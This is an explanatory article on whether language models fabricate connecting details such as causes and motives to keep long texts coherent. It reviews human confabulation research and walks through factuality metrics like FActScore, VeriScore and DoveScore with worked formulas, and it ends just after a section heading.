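# Does the need for coherence make language models invent details in long texts?

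## What is the claim that coherence drives fabrication?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use such models to write biographies, summaries, stories and reports, and the results often contain specific details that are false or that nobody can trace to a source, such as a motive no witness mentioned or a study that does not exist. Researchers usually call these errors hallucinations. One explanation is that a readable text needs causes, motives, transitions and evidence to hold it together, and that a model makes them up when it has none available.

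### How a model writes

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the user's request and whatever it has already written, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A procedure called decoding picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. The probability of a whole response $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to a request $q$ is therefore a product of single steps:

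$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid q, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Greedy decoding, the simplest kind, always picks the most probable token. Other kinds pick tokens at random, favoring more probable ones.

No term in that product measures whether the text is true. The probabilities come from training on text, and because much of that text is accurate, a likely continuation is often also true, as with "The capital of France is". But English has thousands of good ways to finish "As a boy he spent his summers", and at most a few of them are true of the boy in question. Stopping mid-sentence is not a likely continuation either. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that associations in the immediate context can dominate next-token prediction, so that an answer seems to fit even where it conflicts with the facts. They compare this to a well-known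 human error, in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two", although they know that Noah built it.

### What counts as fabricated, and what counts as coherent

A fabricated detail is a specific statement in generated text that is false, or that neither the source nor the world supports. A statement is factual if it agrees with the world, and faithful if it agrees with a given source, such as an article the model has to summarise. Suppose a news story about a mayor omits her age and gets the date of her election wrong. A summary that adds her correct age is factual on that point but unfaithful, though the age is not a fabricated detail because it is true. A summary that repeats the wrong date is faithful but not factual. According to Kim and colleagues, early work on text generation used "hallucination" for unfaithful statements, and the term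 came to include factual errors with the rise of large language models.

A text is coherent when its parts fit together in reference, time, cause and purpose. "The bridge closed because the flood had cracked a pier" makes a causal link. "Two years after the flood, the bridge reopened" makes a temporal one, and "She ran for mayor to get the bridge rebuilt" supplies a motive. A connecting claim is a statement that serves to link others in this way, or evidence brought in to support a conclusion.

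A coherent text can still be wrong. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, uses "coherence" more narrowly, for the internal consistency of a chain of reasoning, and points out that a reader can judge it without looking beyond the text. Judging grounding, the match between the reasoning and reality, requires checking the facts. In experiments on compiler optimisation, which means tuning how software becomes machine instructions, models often chose changes that worked but gave consistent explanations that named the wrong mechanism. Chacón Sartori borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms to say that an explanation can be "lovely" without being "likely".

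### The early life of Doug Sheehan

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write biographies. One prompt asked for around 400 words on the early life of Doug Sheehan, an American soap-opera actor. The instructions required the text to contain only accurate information and to be "comprehensive and detailed". The second requirement is harder to meet when the subject is a soap-opera actor's childhood.

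The response opens with Sheehan's birth on April 27, 1949, in Santa Monica, California. It then describes him as growing up in the "vibrant and culturally rich environment" of Southern California, "exposed to the entertainment industry from a young age".

Anyone can check the date and the town, and both are right. "Southern California" mostly restates Santa Monica, but it also assumes that the family stayed in the area. "Vibrant and culturally rich" would suit almost any large city, and it is hard to imagine a record that could refute it. The exposure to the entertainment industry is a claim about Sheehan in particular, and it connects his birthplace to his career. Biographies of actors usually mention an early influence somewhere between the birth and the first role. A writer who knew nothing about Sheehan's childhood could supply one by reasoning backward from the facts that he was born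 near Hollywood and became an actor.

The phrase may well be true. Zhao and colleagues do not mark it as false, and a child in Santa Monica might easily have come across the film business, but the phrase would read the same if he had not.

A second prompt asked for Sheehan's early life and his career, at around 200 words each. This time the text says only "Growing up in Southern California", without the adjectives, and dates his first significant role to 1979. I doubt that comparing the two versions can show that the longer one added details to connect events. A biography that goes on to the career needs a link between childhood and acting at least as much as one that stops before it. Having half as many words for the childhood explains the plainer style just as well. Both printed extracts also break off early, so the shorter version may mention the entertainment industry later too. Zhao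 and colleagues printed the two versions to illustrate a different question, which was whether a model is more likely to run short of reliable facts when it must write all 400 words on one topic than when it divides them between two.

Other errors reported in the same paper don't appear to connect parts of a story. The model's 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru dates his appointment as Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court to February 2010. The 200-word version gives 2009, which Zhao and colleagues identify as incorrect. The 300-word version dates his permanent appointment to an earlier court to 1997, while the 500-word version gives July 7, 2000. At least one of those two dates is wrong, but neither makes the biography more coherent than the other, so even if coherence drives some fabrication, it does not drive all of it.

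### The human background

The idea that a need for connection produces invention comes partly from the study of people. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) defines clinical confabulation as statements or actions that unintentionally clash with a person's history and situation. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, a man whose memory is impaired after frontal brain damage. Henry says, correctly, that he is married and has four children, but he says he has been married for four months when it has been 30 years. Asked how four months of marriage produced four children, he says, falsely, that he adopted them. The adoption is a clear example of a connecting claim, since it exists only to reconcile one of his statements with another.

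Healthy people do something milder. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson, which Bortolotti discusses, participants chose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but explained the choice by features such as softness or colour.

There is poor clinical evidence for the idea, suggested by these cases, that people invent to fill gaps. If gaps were enough, patients would confabulate wherever their memory fails, but when asked what they did on March 13, 1985, they tend to answer "I don't know", as anyone would. Dalla Barba and La Corte count this against the gap-filling theory. They also report that most confabulations are plausible, with patients typically mistaking a habit or a repeated event for a single episode. Bizarre stories made up less than 5 percent of the total in the studies they review. *Orbitofrontal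 Reality Filtering*, a 2013 article on the same disorder, suggests that gap-filling accounts for some momentary confabulations, but not for the spontaneous kind that patients act on. So in people, at least, a gap alone does not produce an invention, and something familiar usually has to be available to fill it.

Readers fill gaps in a harmless way when they make a bridging inference, which is a link they supply between two statements when the text leaves it out. Papenmeier, Brockhoff and Huff (2019), in *Filling the gap despite full attention*, give the example "Mary poured the water on the bonfire. The fire went out." Readers infer that the water put out the fire, though this isn't stated.

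The inference takes effort. Zhang, Tsimpli and Schmidt (2025), in *Text and picture integration during bridging information processing*, describe an early experiment by Haviland and Clark in which participants read that a man called Eugene got very drunk "again" this Christmas. Those who had read only that he went to a lot of parties had to infer that he had been drunk before, and they needed significantly more time than those who had just read that he was drunk last Christmas.

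Coherence also draws on general knowledge. *Causal inference*, a 2023 article on language and events, reports that people are quicker to answer the question "Do aspirins relieve headaches?" after reading that Sharon took aspirins and her headache went away than after reading sentences linked only in time.

People can even believe they saw an event that they filled in themselves. Papenmeier and colleagues showed 64 students short soccer clips and warned them that half the clips lacked the moment when a player touches or releases the ball. Participants were still more likely to report seeing the missing moment when the next shot showed a fitting consequence, such as the ball in flight, than when it showed something unrelated.

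This both supports and weakens the coherence account. It confirms how much a text depends on connections, but readers make many of those connections themselves, and the two bonfire sentences are coherent with no stated cause. A model could likewise set two facts side by side and let the reader infer the link. Coherence alone therefore never forces a writer to state a cause it does not know. A defender of the account has to add that the texts models learn from, or the genres people ask for, usually state the link.

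### Three meanings of "confabulation"

Several researchers have carried the clinical word over to language models, and they do not mean the same thing by it.

*Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) defines confabulation as "a narrative impulse to schematize the information at hand into self-consistent stories", even where the available details are too few for a story. "Impulse" is a metaphor, but this is the closest published statement of the claim that coherence drives fabrication. As support, the paper reports that hallucinated responses in three dialogue datasets read more like narrative than truthful responses did.

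In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) define a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. For example, when asked for the molecular target of the drug Sotorasib under identical instructions, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The definition excludes errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them.

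In 2026, Kim and colleagues nearly reversed this definition. They reserve "confabulation" for a confident error that survives every rewording of the question, every change of instruction and every decoding setting they try. If any of these yields the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The Sotorasib mistake, a confabulation under the 2024 definition, would therefore be a semantic illusion under theirs, although Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers. The classification also depends on how the models are tested. On trivia questions, Kim and colleagues classed 36 percent of two models' wrong answers as confabulations. When they added an instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share dropped to 4 percent, because most of the other confabulations became admissions of uncertainty.

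The coherence account does not match either of the definitions based on stability. When a text needs a link that the model has not learned, the model might produce a different one on each attempt, or the same stock phrase every time, as with the young actor and the entertainment industry. The term "fabricated detail" avoids this problem because it describes the statement without specifying how the model came to write it.

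### A version that can fail

The coherence account is nearly impossible to refute when stated loosely. Almost any sentence in a decent text connects to its neighbours, so almost any false sentence can be read as a failed attempt to connect. The account needs to make predictions that could turn out wrong. Two such predictions are enough.

The first concerns where errors fall. Among claims about which the model has equal knowledge, connecting claims should be false more often than other claims. If $F$ means that a claim is false and $k$ is a level of knowledge, then

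$$P(F \mid \text{connecting}, k) > P(F \mid \text{other}, k).$$

The condition on knowledge matters because reference works record when a judge took office far more reliably than why she wanted to. A model would therefore probably do worse on motives than on dates even in a quiz, where there is no story to hold together. Without a control for knowledge, an excess of false motives would then show only ignorance of motives. Researchers can measure knowledge separately, at least for single facts. Kim and colleagues treat a fact as accessible to a model if at least one equivalent wording, instruction or decoding setting produces the correct answer, and they find that about ten rewordings give stable results.

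The other prediction is that requiring more connected text should cause a model to fabricate more, even when its knowledge and the length of the text stay the same. One could test this by giving a model the same dozen facts twice, asking once for a list and once for a continuous story of equal length. If the story contains no more fabricated details than the list, that would be evidence against the claim.

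### The rivals

There are four other explanations for the same errors. Zhao and colleagues propose facts exhaustion, in which a model uses its reliable knowledge first and turns to guesses as the text goes on. In snowballing, one error makes further errors more likely because the model conditions on its own text. Sampling noise is the randomness in decoding, which sometimes selects a wrong token when a better one was more probable. The last explanation is that training rewards guessing. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, links confabulation to training objectives that favour a fluent answer over abstention (declining to state something or saying that it is unknown).

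Random sampling doesn't explain why the Sheehan biography put the entertainment industry into his childhood, because Zhao and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout. Facts exhaustion explains the passage about as well as coherence does, since a model with little to report about his childhood still had 400 words to fill.

Some of the rival explanations overlap with the coherence account. Henry's adopted children, for example, are both a snowballed error and an attempt to keep a story consistent. Training could also work through coherence, if it rewards texts that explain everything over texts that leave a gap. Running out of facts is easier to distinguish from coherence, because it gives no reason to expect a model to state false causes more often than false dates when it knows both equally well.

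## How are fabricated details counted, and what does the count miss?

Finding out whether models get causes wrong more often than dates requires counting both kinds of error in real texts. Most researchers now use a program that splits a text into small claims, checks each one against evidence and reports the share that the evidence supports. This works well for dates. Causes are harder to check, and some versions of the method leave them out of the count.

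### From text to score

The usual procedure for counting fabricated details has five steps. A made-up sentence about a mayor called Ana Ruiz can illustrate them: "Because the flood had ruined her father's shop, she ran for office in 2002."

1. A language model splits the sentence into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. It might produce "The flood ruined her father's shop", "She ran for office" and "She ran for office in 2002".
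2. The model makes each claim self-contained, which researchers call decontextualisation. "She" becomes "Ana Ruiz", and "the flood" gets a place and a year if the surrounding text supplies them.
3. A search tool looks for evidence, on Wikipedia or on the open web.
4. A model reads the evidence and decides whether it supports the claim.
5. A formula turns the verdicts into a score.

Suppose all three claims are true, but Ruiz ran for a different reason. The sentence still gets full marks, because none of the three claims states why she ran. Some splitters do include the cause in a claim, such as "Ana Ruiz ran for office because the flood had ruined her father's shop". But such claims fit poorly with the definition of an atomic claim, since a cause joins two pieces of information.

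### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Earlier researchers often judged whole sentences, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found too coarse. A sentence by ChatGPT carried 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40 percent of its sentences mixed supported pieces with unsupported ones. Their score therefore uses atomic claims. For a response $y$ with a set of atomic claims $A_y$, and a knowledge source $C$ such as Wikipedia, it is

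$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } A_y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{|A_y|}$$

A model's FActScore is the average factual precision of its responses to the prompts it answers. Refusals are excluded, so a model can raise its score by declining to write about obscure people.

The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source never contradicts itself. Birth dates checked against Wikipedia come close to meeting these conditions, but claims about motives don't, because biographers can disagree for decades about why someone ran for office.

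Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check the results against Wikipedia. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 percent, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5 percent. ChatGPT's score fell from 80 percent for the best-known people to 16 percent for the most obscure.

The freelancers could also mark a claim as irrelevant. For InstructGPT and ChatGPT, this nearly always meant that the claim depended on an earlier, unsupported one. If a biography includes an invented film role, for instance, a claim about who directed the film is irrelevant even if it is true. Irrelevant claims made up about 14 percent of InstructGPT's total and 10 percent of ChatGPT's. The formula counts them as errors, so one invention can add several errors to the count.

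Precision also doesn't measure what a text leaves out. Min and colleagues print a short biography of Mary I of England which reports that she lost her place in the line of succession and that she became queen, but never explains how she regained her place. Every claim in it can be correct, so the score is high. The biography is also a small counterexample to the coherence account, because the model left a gap in the story instead of supplying a cause.

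Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a model whether each claim is true. Its best variants came within 2 percentage points of the human totals, but part of that accuracy came from mistakes that cancelled out. ChatGPT judged single claims better than a smaller model based on LLaMA did. But most of ChatGPT's mistakes were accepting false claims, so its totals were too high, while the smaller model's mistakes went both ways. Mistakes that cancel out don't matter for ranking models, but comparing false causes with false dates requires the right verdict on each claim.

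SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, used Google Search instead of Wikipedia to check claims. It added steps to rewrite vague claims and discard those irrelevant to the question. It also came with F1@K, a new score based on both how much correct information a response contains and how accurate the response is.

Both methods try to check everything in a text, including jokes, advice and examples. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) counts only verifiable claims, which it defines as descriptions of a single event or state, together with the details, such as time and place, that a reader needs to identify it. Responses to biography prompts yielded 2.08 such claims per sentence, compared with 0.03 for creative-writing prompts, which makes sense because a made-up story has no facts to verify.

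SAFE also tended to split text into claims that were too small. From a passage about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence in exile, it extracted four claims: that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. If only the last were false, a false sentence would still score 75 percent. Three raters compared SAFE's claim lists with VeriScore's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments.

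### When padding pays

F1@K combines precision with recall, the share of an expected amount of information that the response delivers. If a response contains $|A|$ claims, of which $S$ are supported, then

$$P = \frac{S}{|A|}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

where $K$ is the number of supported claims that counts as complete. A response with no supported claims scores zero.

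Suppose $K$ is 64, and a text has 40 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones. Its precision is 40/50, or 0.80, and its recall is 40/64, or 0.625, which gives an F1 of about 0.70. The model then adds ten more claims, half of them false. Precision falls to 45/60, or 0.75, but recall rises to 45/64, or about 0.70, so F1 rises to about 0.73 even though the text has five more false claims.

How bad can the extra claims be before they stop paying? As long as $S$ is below $K$, the formula simplifies to

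$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{|A| + K}$$

Adding claims raises F1 whenever the share of them that is true exceeds $S/(|A|+K)$, which is half the current score. For the first text, the threshold is about 0.35. Even if six of the ten new claims were false, F1 would rise slightly, to 0.71. By this measure, the Sheehan biography's remark about his early exposure to the entertainment industry would be worth including, because a guess of that kind needs to be right only a little more than a third of the time.

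Once a text has $K$ supported claims, its recall is perfect, and further claims raise the score only if they are more accurate than the text so far. The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of $K$. With a $K$ of 32, the same padding would lower the score from 0.89 to 0.86.

Song and colleagues set $K$ separately for each kind of task, at the median number of claims in all the models' responses. It ranged from 11 for everyday chat to 32 for questions about encyclopedic topics, so 64 is high. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which still uses VeriScore as its main measure, sets $K$ at the median number of supported claims instead. Either way, a model's score depends on how much the other models write. If they all pad their responses, $K$ rises, and padding keeps raising scores up to a greater length.

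Two versions of GPT-3.5 scored 56.0 and 43.5 on VeriScore. Song and colleagues attribute the lower score to shorter answers, which averaged about 9 sentences, compared with 16 for the other version. They acknowledge that VeriScore's metric, F1@K, favours long responses, although precision tends to fall as responses get longer.

### How good are the verdicts?

A score can also be wrong because the program misjudges claims. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 786 atomic claims from biographies. Three annotators with full internet access judged each claim, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. FActScore agreed with the majority vote on 70.0 percent of the claims, and SAFE agreed on 84.5 percent.

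Many of FActScore's errors came from checking claims against a single Wikipedia page. Wikipedia's article on the actor Lanny Flaherty does not name the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, so FActScore rejected a correct statement that Taylor Hackford directed it. The article on the film would have confirmed the statement. FActScore also checked claims such as "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without the context needed to identify the film.

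The verdicts from Zhao and colleagues' method, BAFE, matched the annotators' 89.3 percent of the time. BAFE first checks each claim against a Wikipedia page, then rewrites the claims that fail so that they make sense on their own, and runs one Google search for each. SAFE runs five searches per claim. It takes almost 29 minutes and costs about 49 cents per response, compared with about 7 minutes and 7 cents for BAFE. The extra searches in SAFE mostly returned duplicates, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that some of the results led the judge to wrong verdicts.

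These figures are for biographies, where most claims are short. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims from a wider range of texts, using only the search results. They found that 55 percent were supported, just under 3 percent were contradicted, and the other 42 percent were inconclusive. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported," so an error in its count usually means that ten search results failed to confirm a detail, which doesn't show that the detail is fabricated.

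The inconclusive claims matter here because many of them linked one fact to another. Annotators often found evidence for the parts of a claim but none for the connection. One example was the statement that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A search can confirm the victory and the reputation, but it is much less likely to find a page confirming that one solidified the other.

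When the splitter breaks up a connecting claim, a false link goes uncounted and the text looks more accurate than it is. If the claim is kept whole, a true link may be counted as an error because no web page states it.

### Recent error rates

Laboratories have used the same approach on their newer models. According to OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5 percent of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.7 percent for the older o3. At least one major error appeared in 4.8 percent of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 22.0 percent of o3's.

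Language models make far fewer errors in biographies of obscure people when they can browse the web. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, five reasoning models had error rates between 1.0 and 5.7 percent on FActScore's biographies. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* reports rates between 3.7 and 37.7 percent for those five and two others. Without browsing, the same seven models stayed below 6 percent on questions about general concepts.

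The figures for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI described in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), are lower still. According to the news site Aigazine, 0.8 percent of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect and 5.8 percent of its responses contained a major error.

Aigazine lists error rates for the older GPT-5 Thinking of 1.1 percent of claims and 7.3 percent of responses, compared with 4.5 and 4.8 percent in the earlier chart. The rate per claim fell to about a quarter of its old value, while the rate per response rose by about half. A better or worse model would presumably have moved both rates in the same direction, so the prompts, the grader or the method of splitting responses into claims had probably changed. An error rate of 1 percent is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted as a claim.

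These rates are also about a year old. OpenAI has since given ChatGPT new default models, described in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), and published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* in September 2026.

### True events, false story

Even if every claim were judged correctly on its own, the count would still miss errors in how the claims are combined. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of a story in which a woman called Amy breaks up with her violent boyfriend, Mike, and later goes out with John. A false version contains only events that happened in the story, but it puts the outing before the violence, so it looks as if Amy provoked Mike.

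Readers infer a cause even when the text doesn't say "because", as they do with the bonfire. A splitter can't extract the false cause because no sentence states it.

Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark of such cases, called MontageLie. They started with 1,303 long sources, each paired with a correct summary. Of these pairs, 666 came from television transcripts and 637 from literary works. The sources average about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, broke each summary into a list of events in chronological order. A program then shuffled the list, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a new summary from it, one event at a time, under the instruction that each new event took place after the ones already told.

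To control how badly the order was off, Zheng and colleagues counted inversions, which are pairs of events that have swapped places. A list of $n$ events has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the degree of shuffling is

$$\text{ShuffleD} = \frac{\text{number of inverted pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The share of inverted pairs is 0 for the true order and 1 for a complete reversal. Each correct summary got four false counterparts. The "easy" one inverts 80 to 90 percent of the pairs, the "extreme" one inverts only 5 to 15 percent, and the other two fall in between.

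GPT-4o-mini also paraphrased all the summaries, true and false, using devices such as flashback. The paraphrases test whether an evaluator can distinguish changes to the events from changes in how they are told. For example, a true summary is still true if it is rewritten to open with a divorce and then go back to the wedding.

Two annotators reviewed the false summaries for 50 of the items. They found that 98 to 100 percent of the summaries, depending on the difficulty level, left the individual events unchanged, and that 94 to 98 percent read smoothly. A text can therefore be coherent and correct about every event but still tell a false story.

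The benchmark measures evaluators by AUC, the chance that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen true summary higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 50 percent is no better than tossing a coin.

FActScore reached 50.5. Even a perfect judge of separate claims would give both summaries full marks and make every comparison a tie, so a weak judge model doesn't explain the score. Methods that check one sentence at a time did slightly better, and the best reached 56.6.

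GPT-4o-mini achieved the highest result, 64.2, when given the source and the whole summary and asked for a score. FActScore used the same model as its judge, so reading the text in one piece raised the result by almost 14 points. GPT-4o-mini's result still fell from 68.8 on the easy summaries to 58.6 on the extreme ones.

Zheng and colleagues did not try a frontier model as a whole-text judge, and a current one might well do much better than that ceiling. The other models they tried in that role were open ones with at most 70 billion parameters. Switching models would not fix FActScore, though, because its problem lies in what the judge is given.

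Min and colleagues warned in 2023 that their score might not suit texts with implicit deception, though they had human writers in mind. A language model can put two events in the wrong order without intending to deceive. MontageLie can't be used to measure how often that happens, because its false summaries were produced deliberately.

### Checking the order

Zheng and colleagues also propose a repair, DoveScore. It divides the claims in a text into descriptive ones, such as "Octopuses have three hearts", and events, such as a resignation. It checks both kinds against the source in the usual way. Then it takes the events that passed and sorts them twice, once by their order in the source and once by their order in the text under test. The share of pairs that agree is the event order score:

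$$S_{EO} = 1 - \text{ShuffleD}$$

If $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of correct events and correct descriptions, and $\alpha$ is the share of all claims that are events, then

$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha \, S_E \, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

The story about Amy can be split into three events: the violence, the breakup and the outing. If the false version moves the outing to the front, two of the three pairs of events are in the wrong order, so $S_{EO}$ is one third. A text containing only these three events, in that order, would score 100 percent on FActScore and 33 percent on DoveScore.

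In practice the gain is smaller. The table gives AUC on MontageLie.

| Evaluator | What it checks | Easy | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | separate claims | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore | separate sentences | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | the whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore | separate claims and the order of events | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

DoveScore outperforms FActScore by 14.8 points but outperforms the simple whole-text judge by only 1, and it does slightly worse than that judge on the extreme summaries. The formula partly explains this. If a summary inverts only a tenth of the pairs, $S_{EO}$ is 0.9, and a few wrong verdicts on the claims themselves can easily hide the difference.

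The benchmark also somewhat favours DoveScore, which penalises texts by the same quantity that the benchmark's builders used to corrupt them. DoveScore adds a check on sequence, but a text that tells everything in the right order and then invents a motive would pass that check unless the splitter listed the motive as a separate claim.

### Making a claim stand alone

Splitting is not the only step that can lose a connection. The step after it, decontextualisation, can lose one or add one.

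Suppose a text says: "Ruiz's father lost his shop in the flood of 1998. The next year she entered politics." The second sentence needs a name and a date before anyone can check it on its own. "Ana Ruiz entered politics in 1999" is a fair version. "Ana Ruiz entered politics after her father lost his shop" also stands alone, but it states a connection that the original only hints at. If the two events were unrelated, an evaluator that read the sentence as giving her motive could blame the model for a claim that the rewriting program made.

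The program can just as easily lose the link between two facts. If the text continues "That was what made her run for mayor", the program has to work out what "that" refers to. It may extract only "Ana Ruiz ran for mayor", which is easy to confirm but leaves out her reason for running, the point of the sentence.

FActScore skips this step, while SAFE rewrites claims after splitting them. VeriScore splits and rewrites at once, using up to three sentences before the current one and one after it. That window is usually enough to resolve a pronoun, but it won't include a cause given two paragraphs earlier.

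Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, tested how faithfully three splitters break text into claims, using 200 GPT-4 responses on a wide range of topics and two language models as judges. By the first judge's count, VeriScore's claims were the most often self-contained, at 98.0 percent, but the original text supported only 97.0 percent of them, compared with 98.5 percent for Liu and colleagues' own method. When they read the claims themselves, they found that VeriScore sometimes added context that was not in the text. The third splitter, which forces every claim into a subject, a relation and an object, did worst, with only 92.9 percent of its claims supported.

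A three percent rate of bad rewrites is negligible for a claim picked at random, but the bad rewrites probably cluster on connecting claims, since a standalone fact such as a birth date is easy to rewrite correctly. Liu and colleagues don't report whether they do.

### Do the 2026 methods keep the link?

Several methods from 2026 try to stop connections from getting lost. TriQua, Liu and colleagues' method, stores a simple fact as a triple, such as (France, is located in, Europe). To a more complicated fact it attaches qualifiers, which can record a time, a place, a cause or a position in a sequence. The Ruiz sentence might become (Ana Ruiz, ran for, office) with two qualifiers, one for the year and one for the ruined shop as the cause. The triple and each qualifier count as one unit:

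$$\text{TriQuaScore} = \frac{\text{supported units}}{\text{all units}}$$

with repeated units counted once. If only the cause is false, the sentence scores two out of three. VeriScore would probably keep the sentence as a single claim and give it zero, and FActScore might give it full marks. For anyone studying connecting claims this is a real improvement, because the cause gets its own verdict.

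The evidence that TriQuaScore works is less direct. Liu and colleagues compared it with human verdicts on 157 ChatGPT biographies and found a correlation of about 0.9, with a somewhat lower average error than VeriScore's. But the human verdicts come from FActScore's data, so they apply to atomic claims. If annotators never judged whether a cause was right, catching false causes would not improve a method's agreement with them, and could even reduce it.

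TriQua also lets a qualifier modify only the triple, never another qualifier. This keeps the claims tidy, but a chain of causes has to be split into separate facts, as when the flood ruined the shop, the loss drove Ruiz into politics, and her campaign got the bridge rebuilt.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead avoids splitting sentences where it can. It draws a small graph of each sentence, with the people, places and things as points. A line joins two points if the sentence explicitly connects them, for instance by a cause or a time. If the graph is compact, the program checks the whole sentence at once. If the graph is spread out or in separate pieces, the program checks the connections one by one, using the full sentence as context. Where the evidence doesn't settle a connection, it writes a new claim about that part and searches again.

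Both cases preserve the sentence's wording, including any "because". Wang and colleagues report the best average results across five underlying models, on a test set that includes 5,020 sentences from 380 long responses. But the count is coarser, because one wrong connection makes the whole sentence wrong. This brings back the problem that led Min and colleagues to use atomic claims.

Research reports are harder still to check, because their important claims often combine several sources. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, also judge whole sentences, but their program first reads the entire report for context. It then searches for documents, summarises them, generates follow-up questions about details and repeats the process if the evidence is insufficient. On their benchmark, the program was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE.

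To build that benchmark, Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level training to check reports on questions from their own fields. The researchers included hidden test claims with known answers, some of them sentences with inserted errors, such as a reversed cause or two separate findings merged into one. The specialists judged 60.8 percent of the test claims correctly. Four out of five test claims were unsupported, so if the scoring only distinguished supported from unsupported, someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 80 percent.

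The same specialists did much better as auditors. When they were shown the reasons for an existing verdict and for a program's objection to it, and had to choose between the two, their accuracy rose over four rounds to 90.9 percent. This casts some doubt on the human verdicts behind the other methods. Agreement of 89 percent with three annotators is reassuring for a biography, but it is little evidence of accuracy on claims that even experts often misjudge on their own.

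In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) train a small model to list the relations in a sentence, including causal and temporal ones, before splitting it into claims that must preserve those relations. Across six tests, the trained model scored 71.8 on a measure that averages performance on supported and unsupported claims. Without this training, the same model scored 69.8 using VeriScore's instructions.

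It isn't clear that listing the relations helped, because without the training, Magomere and colleagues' instructions scored about 69.2, slightly below VeriScore's. Their comparison also shows that the number of claims depends heavily on the splitter. From the same texts, FActScore's instructions produced 23 claims on average and VeriScore's about 8.

Splitting may not be worthwhile for short texts. When Liu and colleagues gave strong models the evidence and asked them to check short but complex claims, the models did best with the claims left whole. TriQua scored nearly as well with one model (85.9 against 86.2) but about 4 points lower with another.

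All of these methods handle causes stated within a single sentence better than causes implied only by the order of sentences, which they still mostly can't check. Each of ElementCheck's graphs covers only one sentence, and DeepFact uses the whole report as context but checks each sentence separately. MontageLie would be a good test for both.

### What this means for the coherence account

The coherence account predicts that errors will concentrate in connecting claims, which these methods handle worst. Suppose a model writes a life story with 40 ordinary claims, 4 of them false, and 10 connecting claims, 5 of them false. The story's true error rate is 9 out of 50, or 18 percent. A splitter that discards the connecting claims would give a rate of 4 out of 40, or 10 percent.

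Now suppose the model gives the same 40 ordinary claims as a plain list, with the same 4 errors. The list also scores 10 percent. A researcher comparing the two scores would conclude that telling a story makes no difference to accuracy, even though the story contains five invented connections that the list doesn't.

The count can also be too high. If the splitter keeps all ten connections and the search confirms none of them, the story's error rate is 14 in 50, or 28 percent. Five of those connections are true and would count as fabrications only because they appear on no page the search could find. The coherence account would then look stronger than it should.

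Claims that connect events are easier to check when the model writes from a document that gives the reasons for events as well as the events themselves. An annotator can then look up whether each reason the model gives is in the document. The annotator has to mark these connecting claims and report their error rate separately, since a single rate for the whole text can hide whether they are wrong more or less often than other claims.

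## Do fabricated details gather where a story needs connecting?

The available studies answer this question only indirectly. Large language models add unsupported causes and relationships, and in two recent experiments they did worse on causes and inner states than on timing or the roles a person held. But the coherence account makes a prediction about what share of the links in a text are false, and most studies instead report what share of the errors are false links.

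### Shares and rates

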